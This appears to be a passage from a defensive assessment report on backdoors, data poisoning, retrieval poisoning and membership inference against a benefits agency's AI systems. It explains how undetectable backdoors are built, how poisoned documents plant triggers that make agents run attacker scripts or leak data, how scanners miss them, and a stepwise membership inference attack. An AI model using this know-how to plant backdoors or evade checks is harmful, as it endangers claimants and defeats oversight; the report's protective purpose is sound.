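*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) also considers an attacker who leaves the system alone until it has passed its assessment. Suppose an unattacked system passes with probability 95%, nobody checks it afterwards, and each later attack succeeds 20% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 190. A longer or stricter test lowers this number only if it also passes fewer sound systems. Singh shows that continued monitoring can limit the damage if someone can withdraw the approval. For System B, this would mean checking drafts for other people's data after launch and being ready to switch retrieval off.

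### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model is right 90% of the time, but its developer has built in a backdoor and sells tax evaders small changes that get any return past the screen, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street".

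Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a developer can make some backdoors undetectable. The scope of the proof depends on whether the buyer can inspect the model or only query it.

A developer can plant a backdoor in any kind of classifier and hide it from buyers who can only send inputs and read outputs. The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The developer adds a small program that checks whether part of each input, such as the last digits of the amounts, is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the program overrides the model's answer. Otherwise the model behaves as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and altered models differ.

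The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. If one input in 2^128 carries a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion random inputs a second for a century would have about one chance in 10^20 of finding one.

Someone who can read the program might notice that it checks signatures, but still could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor. The developer also needs room in the input for the signature, and a form made up of tick-boxes has much less than a scanned letter.

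The 2022 proof covers far fewer models when buyers can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. In that case, it applies to two types of network with a single hidden layer, in which the developer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the rest. A dishonest developer draws those weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to any input changes its classification. For one type of network, finding the pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which are also the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the other, the proof relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature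 version, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the secret pattern.

Most modern networks have many layers and train all of them. Other researchers extended the guarantee to arbitrary networks with a technique for scrambling programs, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes that technique as still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the 2022 method to modern image classifiers. In one example, the backdoored network labelled 93% of altered ship pictures as trucks, compared with 33% for the clean network. Its overall accuracy was 91%, compared with 94% for the clean network. A buyer without a clean copy for comparison would have had no reason to find 91% suspicious.

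*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for some networks with many layers. Even unlimited computing power would not be enough to reliably tell an honest model from a backdoored one. The backdoor is a secret change that the developer can make to any input, making it quite different without much affecting the output. A fraudster might use one to make a suspicious file look like a harmless one. Honest models also have pairs of very different inputs with similar outputs, but finding them without the secret would take an infeasible amount of computing.

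The guarantee holds only if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers roughly preserve differences between inputs, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. It is stronger when the first layer compresses the input more. If that layer compresses n numbers to m, a detector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For example, compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a limit of about 0.1. The guarantee would not cover System A if it took 50 numbers per claim and adjusted all its weights in training.

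Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the 2022 lattice-based backdoor. Someone without the key can find altered inputs at least as powerful as those the key provides, so the key gives its owner no advantage.

A fraud ring that can only poison training data is in a weaker position than a dishonest developer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker cannot protect a backdoor cryptographically if the secret rule for its trigger reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. The training procedure has to learn the rule from those labels to install the backdoor, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. Choosing a harder rule would not help the attacker, because a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard to install.

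Kaneko's defender needs both full access to the model and a set of examples that includes some triggering inputs. The agency might have those after an investigation, but probably not before. The theorem also does not cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to a secret key.

This means that an assessor cannot rule out a backdoor by testing a supplier's model and has to look at how the supplier made it, though it does not suggest that suppliers commonly plant backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that even proof that the supplier used the right algorithm and data is not enough if the supplier chose the random numbers. The agency can choose these numbers when it retrains System A but not for System B's language model, so the residual risk should include the chance of a backdoor in that model.

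### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An agency that suspects a backdoor could try to disrupt it by training the model a little further. This may not work, because the 2022 paper shows how to build a network whose weights do not change under standard further training. The paper also discusses smoothing, which means running the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averaging the answers. Smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is larger than the changes that trigger it. However, a developer who knows how much noise the agency will add can design a backdoor that survives it, and too much noise makes the model useless on ordinary inputs.

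The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues takes a different approach, which it compares to washing one's hands without being able to see the germs. It builds on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds and subtracts numbers gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, and an attacker has made sure that 40 + 25 is one of them. Instead of asking for 40 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 17, and asks for 40 + 17 and 25 − 17. The user then asks for the sum of the two answers, 57 + 8, and gets 65. (The method uses arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock, so that the numbers in each question can be fully random.)

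All three answers are right with probability 0.85^3, or about 61%. That is lower than the 85% for a single answer, but the user can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the majority result. After 101 rounds, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time, and the attacker gains nothing from corrupting one particular question.

This applies to a learned model only if the correct answers follow a pattern that lets the user combine answers to random questions. The 2024 paper proves its results for answers close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class of yes/no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The results hold even if the model is arbitrarily malicious, but they do not cover language models. A simple eligibility rule with two or three thresholds might qualify. Deciding whether a claim deserves a caseworker's attention is less clear-cut, so the agency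 would have to show that System A's task qualifies before relying on the guarantee.

### Differential privacy

Privacy tests have the same weakness as other clean tests, since a failed attempt to identify someone in the training data says little about what a better attempt would find. Differential privacy instead puts a limit on every possible attempt. It is a property of the training procedure, which must include some randomness. Take any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set E of possible trained models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

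P(model in E, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in E, without the record) + δ,

and if the same holds with the two datasets swapped. A small ε means that the record hardly affects which model comes out. The second number, δ, allows for a small probability of exceeding that limit, and developers usually set it close to zero. In practice, they limit how far any one record can move the weights at each training step and then add random noise.

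The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let E be the set of models for which an attacker concludes that a given claimant's record was in the training data. If the record was there, the probability of landing in E is the attacker's true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability of landing in E is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives the bound that *That which we call private* (2019) uses:

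true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Suppose an attacker wants to accuse people of having been under investigation and accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With δ near zero and ε = 1, the attacker can correctly identify at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or 0.27%, of the people who were in the data. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the bound is 298%, so it no longer limits the attacker. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) includes a second limit that still caps the true-positive rate at about 99.97%, which is too high to offer meaningful protection.

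ε can also be read as a limit on how much an attacker can learn. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that when δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the odds that a record was in the data by at most e^ε. The table shows the resulting limits.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Highest certainty, starting from 1% | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
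|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |

Some reports give only the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates. At ε = 1, this gap can be at most 46 percentage points, and *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that attackers can reach this limit in some cases. At the same ε, an attacker who tolerates very few false positives can achieve a true-positive rate of at most 0.27%, so an assessor should ask for both rates.

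Testers can also use the bound to catch a false claim. If a supplier claims ε = 1 and an attack reliably achieves 5% true positives at 0.1% false positives, the real ε must be at least ln 50, about 3.9. But testing cannot confirm that ε is low. For that, the assessor has to examine the training code and check how the supplier calculated ε.

The assessor should also check what ε covers. The definition protects one record, so a claimant with five claims in the data gets a bound based on 5ε. At ε = 1, that raises the limit in the example from 0.27% to about 15%. Retraining also increases the total. If the agency retrains System A every month with ε = 1, and an attacker can query all twelve versions, a claim that stays in the data all year has a total ε of 12 under the simplest accounting. More careful accounting can give a lower total, but the agency needs a yearly limit as well as a monthly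 one.

A large ε does not prove that a model leaks. The standard definition of differential privacy guards against an attacker who knows every record except the one in question, and few real attackers know that much. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) analyses a weaker attacker, who does not know which half of a pool of records went into training. It constructs a procedure with no finite ε that still limits this attacker to two correct guesses in three. When ε is large, the assessor cannot tell from ε alone whether the model leaks, and needs measurements from actual attacks.

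### Voting among models trained on separate data

A method based on voting limits how much damage one training record can do, much as differential privacy limits how much one record can reveal. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part using only the record's own contents, so adding one record never moves another. An inserted record therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote.

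Suppose the agency replaces System A with 49 such models, and 35 vote to flag a claim while 14 vote to let it through. Each inserted record can switch at most one vote from the majority to the minority. Ten insertions could reduce the count to 25 against 24, which still flags the claim, but an eleventh could reverse the result. In general, the result can withstand a number of insertions equal to half the lead, rounded down. Here, (35 − 14)/2 = 10.5, which rounds down to 10. Altering an existing record counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so the guarantee covers only five altered records.

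This guarantee is called a certificate. It holds however clever the attacker is, which no number of passed tests could establish, and it does not require clean training data. If up to ten of the ring's records are already in the training data, the agency knows that the result would have been the same without them. The result could still be wrong, because 35 models can make the same mistake. A certificate also does not protect against evasion or against a supplier who edits the weights. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it covers backdoors only if the attacker has to poison training data to make them work.

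Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Levine and Feizi got 70.16% accuracy with 50 parts, 55.65% with 250 and 44.52% with 1,000. With 50 parts, half the test pictures were classified correctly and certified against nine insertions or deletions. With 250 parts, that number fell to five, because the individual models had become so poor that they seldom agreed. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, 1,200 parts still gave 95.85% accuracy, and half the test pictures were classified correctly and certified against 448 insertions or deletions. The agency would have to try this on its own claims to find out which case System A resembles.

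*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, no defence can do better than this kind of voting by more than a constant factor, which still leaves room for improvement. The original certificate assumes that one bad record is enough to turn a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) analyse each model to calculate how many changed labels it would take. If each of the 49 models needed at least three, an attacker would have to change 33 labels to turn eleven votes, and the certificate would rise to 32. On CIFAR-10, ten parts analysed in this way withstood up to 26.5% more label changes in the median than 1,000 parts did. The main version of the method gives exact answers for idealised, infinitely wide networks and covers only changes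 to labels, so it would not protect System A from a ring that files new claims.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) apply voting to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divided 50,000 examples of agents choosing software tools into 500 parts and adapted a small language model to each part. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without this extra training. Running all 500 models on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, although an agency with enough processors could run them in parallel.

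The guarantee is much weaker for long text, since a change to one word affects everything after it. With 20 models trained on examples of preferred answers, basic voting guaranteed only about the first six tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer against a single poisoned example, whereas System B's drafts run to hundreds of words. The certificates also cover only the data used to adapt the model, not the much larger body of text its supplier first trained it on.

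For System A, the agency would have to compare the certificate with the number of records an attacker could realistically add. If the agency keeps old claims in the training data, a fraud ring that files two claims a month will have added more than ten within six months. System A's feedback loop also makes altered records harder to count. If a poisoned claim changes the flag on another claim whose vote was close, a caseworker may treat that second claim differently and give it a different label. It then enters next month's training data as another altered record, although the ring never touched it.

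## Experiments on corrupted training data and altered models

A certificate from a voting scheme covers every attack up to a certain size. For a model without such a certificate, such as the language model in System B, an assessor must rely on experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupt a model and measure the effect. The results depend heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do, so a success rate measured on one system may not apply to another.

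### Changed labels and added records in a classifier

An attacker can corrupt a classifier's training data by changing the labels on existing records or by adding new records. A much simplified version of System A sorts claims into groups and flags every new claim in a group if caseworkers found errors in at least 20% of the group's past claims. One group, self-employed people who recently moved house, has 200 past claims, of which 60 had errors. That is 30%, so this version flags all new claims in the group.

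An attacker who can change labels needs to turn 21 of the 60 errors into approvals, which brings the share down to 39/200, or 19.5%. An attacker who can only file honest claims has to add 101 of them, because 60/301 is 19.9%. One changed label has about the same effect as five new claims. If the agency trains on 240,000 claims, the 21 changed labels are fewer than one in 10,000, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

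The damage can continue after the attack ends. Ten more claims with the usual error rate would bring the group back to 42/210, or exactly 20%. But System A has stopped flagging the group, so caseworkers no longer check its claims closely. If the agency records unflagged claims as approved, all ten count as honest and the share falls to 18.6%.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor by changing labels. Smith and Ingram cite work from 2023 in which researchers inserted a trigger by changing only the labels in the training records.

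There is much less evidence on tables of incomes and addresses than on pictures and text. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, covered image, language, cybersecurity and reinforcement-learning models, but not administrative records. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) warns that a detection technique that works on one kind of data often fails on another. The agency can easily get its own figures by copying its training data, changing 5, 20 or 50 labels in one group, retraining System A on the copy each time, and counting how many flags change.

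### Planted documents in a language model

A language model learns mainly from running text, so an attacker plants documents or example conversations in its training data. In a small example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a developer trains a model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger" in front of some training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. After training, the model accepts almost any suggestion that follows the phrase. It still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as it would without the backdoor.

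In System B, a claimant could use a backdoor like this to gain money. If the claimant wrote the phrase at the top of a letter, the system might draft a reply that agreed with the claimant's account of what the agency owed.

### Whether larger models need more poison

Earlier researchers usually measured poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models would be hard to attack. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens to poison a model trained on 260 billion. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch.

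The team trained each model size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The poisoned documents were meant to train the models to produce gibberish after the keyword `<SUDO>`. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the keyword and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test the models, the team had them continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the keyword and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it, and a rise of more than 50 means noticeably worse text.

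With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200, while the attack failed at every size with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and training on more than 20 times as much clean data made almost no difference.

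The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They trained a chat model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The study's largest model was small by current standards, and the team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says that earlier work found it harder to plant behaviours such as bypassing safety rules than to plant gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly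 notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

### Planting more harmful behaviour

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text and turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose, as if it were a technical fact, that a certain trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. All the later training data was clean.

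The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which stood in for the name of a targeted organisation. An attacker targeting the benefits agency could use its name in the same way, and staff would then set off the backdoor themselves by working in their own folders.

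*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested poisoned fine-tuning data. The training set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Corrupting 90 of those 4,500 examples (2%) was enough for the attack to reach a success rate of over 90%.

| Planted behaviour | Experiment | Amount of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a keyword | Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | Worked at every model size |
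| Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | 90 fine-tuning examples | Over 90% of triggered prompts |
| Running a script, path trigger | Hu and colleagues | About 500,000 documents | 92.7% of prompts, at least once in 32 tries |
| Running a script, rare string | Hu and colleagues | About 500,000 documents | 10.5% of prompts, at least once in 32 tries |
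| Running a script, rare string | Hu and colleagues | 2,500 documents | 1.4% of prompts, at least once in 32 tries |

The figures for running a script come from the 4-billion-weight model, and the last of them comes from a single training run. They suggest that training a model to carry out a complicated behaviour takes far more poisoned data than training it to produce gibberish, so an assessor should not treat 250 documents as a general threshold.

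Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the command even once. A result of 92.7% on that measure is compatible with an average success rate of only about 8% per try. The measure is reasonable for an agent that encounters the trigger every day, but it overstates how reliable the backdoor would be for an attacker with one chance.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

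Suppliers usually follow the first round of training with fine-tuning and then preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether these later stages remove the effects of poisoned data from the web, as a supplier might argue they do.

In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after clean fine-tuning and on 91.3% after clean preference training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, by contrast, clean preference training switched off the backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

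The effect of model size is also inconsistent. Hu and colleagues' path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest finished agent, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend with poison that promoted one company over a rival. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. The two studies tested different behaviours and used different styles of poisoned text, which may explain the conflict. Until someone resolves this conflict, a supplier's later safety training is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

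Fine-tuning is also the stage a public body is most likely to run itself. If the agency fine-tuned System B on caseworkers' past replies, one dishonest caseworker could write 90 poisoned examples during ordinary work.

### Poisoned document stores

An attacker can also influence System B without affecting its training, by putting false material among the documents it retrieves. For the attack to work, the search has to select the planted document and the model has to rely on it. The search is more likely to select a document that repeats the wording of common questions, and the model is more likely to rely on it if it looks like official guidance.

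The harm depends on which collection the attacker can write to. A claimant's letter goes into that claimant's own file, so a false statement in it should affect only replies about that claim. But if System B also searches a shared library of guidance notes, a forged note saying that recent movers need no proof of rent could affect every housing claim it matches. The note would take effect as soon as the library indexed it, without the monthly retraining that System A needs.

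Deleting the note stops new errors, but the agency still has to find the replies based on it, because System B may later retrieve them from the case files. Retrieval can also deliver a trigger to a model that already has a backdoor. Anthropic gives the example of attackers placing a trigger on websites so that a poisoned model breaks down when it retrieves those pages.

Agents with long-term memory face a similar attack, in which a document leads the agent to store false information and use it later. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that when attacks succeeded, the model paid more attention to the planted text relative to the rest of the document. A monitor could look for this pattern by watching a few parts of the model, though the useful parts vary between models. The paper leaves integrating such a monitor into a working system to future research.

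The agency can run a simpler test on System B by listing who may add to each collection, planting a harmless false note in a test copy, and counting how many drafts repeat it.

### Changing the weights of a finished model

An intruder who can write to the model file can change the model's behaviour without poisoning the agency's data. They can edit the weights directly, or fine-tune the model on a few bad examples and put it back. This leaves no false claim or document in the agency's records for an investigator to find, and the new behaviour starts as soon as the program loads the file.

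If the agency retrains System A from scratch each month, retraining also erases any edits to its weights, so the intruder would have to return or alter the training program. System B's language model may stay in place for a year or more, so edits to it could last that long. The agency can easily detect an edited model file if it has a trustworthy record of the original to compare it with. This check can't detect poisoning that was in the data from the start, because the model file is exactly what training produced.

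### Can attackers get at the data?

Researchers who poison their own training data don't have to get their text into someone else's training set, which may be the hardest part of an attack. Anthropic raises this objection to its own study. It says this step is attackers' main difficulty, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

In 2023 researchers found that an outsider could buy enough expired web addresses to poison one large public dataset for as little as $60, according to guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025).

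Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a large public web crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would therefore have to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated software. Inserting text through adverts did not work at all, because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

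The attack is probably harder than this estimate suggests. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain much less poisoned text than 250 of those documents. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish attacks but left about two-thirds of the false claims intact.

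One reported case occurred outside the laboratory. According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne rely on an article that the researcher co-wrote.

The objection is strongest for an outsider who tries to poison System B's language model through the web, because the outsider cannot know which model the agency will buy. It is weak for System A, because every claimant supplies data that the agency later trains on, and an attacker could change the labels with one stolen password.

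### A compromised caseworker account

Suppose a fraud ring tricks a caseworker into giving away a password. The ring logs in, finds 21 closed claims from self-employed people who recently moved, and changes their outcomes from "error" to "approved". At the end of the month, the training job uses the changed labels to produce a model that no longer flags claims from such people. Overall accuracy looks normal, so an employee deploys the model, and the ring starts filing false claims.

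In May 2025 six security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand issued the joint guidance that the Australian centre published. It recommends that the agency keep a provenance record, which shows where each piece of data came from and what happened to it, in a ledger that people can add to but not overwrite. Whoever changes a record should sign the change digitally. The agency should also store a cryptographic hash of the data, a short code that changes if anything in the data changes. If the data no longer matches the hash before a training run, the agency should abort the run and audit the database.

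A signature would not stop the ring, because the system would sign the changes with the stolen account's own key, and a hash taken after the changes would also match. The ledger is more useful because it lets an assessor list every closed claim whose outcome someone altered. Twenty-one changes by one account would stand out if caseworkers normally make one or two a month. The guidance gives no detection rates for these measures, so an assessor should ask the agency to make test changes and see whether anyone notices.

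As another check, senior staff could verify the outcomes of 500 past claims, keep those claims out of training and test every new model on them. However, a random 500 of the 240,000 claims would include, on average, only 0.4 from the affected group. The agency would do better to verify a few dozen claims from each group that matters.

The agency can also run the new and previous models on the same claims and compare the results. In this example, every claim from the affected group would lose its flag at once. The guidance treats sudden changes as more likely to be an attack and slow ones as ordinary drift, the gradual change in claims over time. An attacker could exploit this by altering two labels a month, so the agency should also compare each model with one from a year earlier.

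The guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples, provided that there are few of them. This advice now looks doubtful, because Souly and colleagues, who published five months later, found that extra clean data barely helped against a few hundred poisoned documents. In System A, clean claims would help only if they fell into the affected group and a caseworker checked them properly. The agency should use the ledger to restore the 21 labels and then retrain. It also has to review claims that went through unflagged in the meantime, because their labels may be wrong too.

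### A purchased model altered before delivery

System B's supplier might start with a freely available model and adapt it. An intruder at the supplier could fine-tune the model to leak case data in response to certain words, then leave the altered file for the supplier to package and sign. The agency would check the hash and signature on delivery and find both valid, because these checks prove only that the file has not changed since it was signed. The guidance also advises buyers to ask for a formal certificate that a model is free of known compromised data, but an honest supplier that had not noticed the intruder would still provide one.

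Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to detect poisoned or backdoored models. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoors added through fine-tuning activated on more than 94% of queries containing the trigger, while lowering scores on a standard test by less than 1%. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored an average of 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

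A test is more likely to detect a backdoor if it records what the model does as well as what it writes. The data-leaking backdoors with two- or three-word triggers also activated by mistake in 0.1% to 0.3% of ordinary queries. At 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 ordinary queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one accidental leak, provided it logged every connection the model tried to make.

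*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that this test would miss. The compromised agent behaves normally until the computer's date is in 2026, when it adds an extra action that sends login credentials to the attacker. An acceptance test in December 2025 would have found nothing, however many queries it used. Testers can set the clock forward, but they cannot try every condition that might trigger a backdoor, so the agency also needs to inspect the model's actions after it goes live.

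If the original model is public, the agency can compare the delivered version with it. Any adaptation changes the weights, so the hard part is telling harmful changes from intended ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a comparison method on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts randomly sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The method ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of arithmetic and digits. The ranking gave a reviewer a short list to read, though the related text would not itself have triggered the backdoor.

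### How well backdoor scanners work

A scanner examines a model for signs of a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. TrojAI's teams mostly used two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast but works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes more computing but generally did better in the programme's tests.

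Independent testers ran the scanners on models that the teams had not seen. They scored each scanner by how reliably it ranked backdoored models above clean ones, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In a 2024 round on language models, the testers included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' scanners scored 1.0. The testers then ran the same scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst results were little better than chance. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

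Twelve models are too few for firm conclusions, but unreliable backdoors still matter because a ring that can send System B fifty letters does not need a trigger that works every time.

Microsoft released research on a newer scanner in February 2026. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the data that poisoned them. The scanner extracts these fragments and tests which of them change the model's behaviour in suspicious ways. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

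The scanner detected 88% of the backdoored models in the test. If an assessor puts the chance of a backdoor in a supplier's model at 1%, a clean scan lowers it to about 0.12%, assuming that the backdoor resembles those in the test. The scanner works best on triggers that produce one fixed response, and Microsoft warns that it may miss others. The test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner also needs the model file, so the agency cannot use it on a model that it reaches only through the supplier's online service.

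False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI too. Models often learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a scanner can mistake these for planted triggers. An attacker may still be able to exploit such a shortcut, so the agency should investigate an alarm even if it trusts the supplier.

Other detectors check each input while the model is running. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), all the methods tested scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well. When attacks are rare, even a detector with a good score can create a lot of work for staff. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary letters would produce 500 false alarms for every 10,000 letters, even if none of the letters contained an attack.

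If a scanner flags System B's model and the agency confirms the problem, the agency should replace the model. TrojAI's teams weakened backdoors by retraining models or removing parts of them, but Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. Until it replaces the model, the agency can block the model's outgoing connections and restrict it to the files of the caseworker using it.

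## Experiments on recovering personal records from AI systems

An attacker may want to get true information out of an AI system instead of putting false information in. Suppose a woman discovers that her landlord knows she claims housing support, and the benefits agency suspects that one of its AI systems leaked this. The leak could have happened in three ways.

A model may have memorised personal data from its training records. If the agency had fine-tuned System B on old letters, the model might complete "You can reach me on" with a letter writer's phone number. Extraction tests look for this kind of leak, and the fix is to retrain the model without the data.

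System A never prints a record, but it may be slightly more confident about claims it trained on, so someone could infer from its outputs that a particular person's claim was in the training data. Membership inference tests measure how reliably this can be done.

Alternatively, System B may have retrieved her file for someone who had no right to see it. The evidence for this is in access rights and search logs. A supplier's assurance that its model does not memorise personal data is irrelevant to this possibility.

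### A membership inference attack, step by step

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which introduced the attack, gives the example of a model trained only on patients with one disease, so finding out that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. System A has the same problem, because everyone in its training data has claimed benefits.

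Suppose an attacker has a copy of the woman's claim and can see System A's scores. The most effective attacks work roughly as follows.

1. The attacker gathers similar records and trains 128 imitations of System A, called reference models. Her claim goes into the training data of half of them.
2. The attacker submits her claim to every reference model and notes its confidence in the correct answer. The models that trained on her claim typically give about 95%, and the others about 88%.
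3. The attacker converts each confidence p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a bell curve to each group. The curves have means of 3.0 and 2.0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5.
4. The attacker submits the claim to System A, which gives log-odds of 2.9. The height of the first curve at 2.9 is proportional to e^(−0.02) and that of the second to e^(−1.62), so this result is about five times as likely if System A trained on her claim.
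5. If this likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, the attacker concludes that her claim was in the training data.

A ratio of five multiplies the odds by five. An attacker who started 50% sure would be 83% sure, while one who started 5% sure would be only 21% sure.

The woman's landlord knows her address and rent but probably not the rest of her claim. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the attack would be far more worrying if it worked with much less information about the person.

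### Why success needs a low false-positive rate

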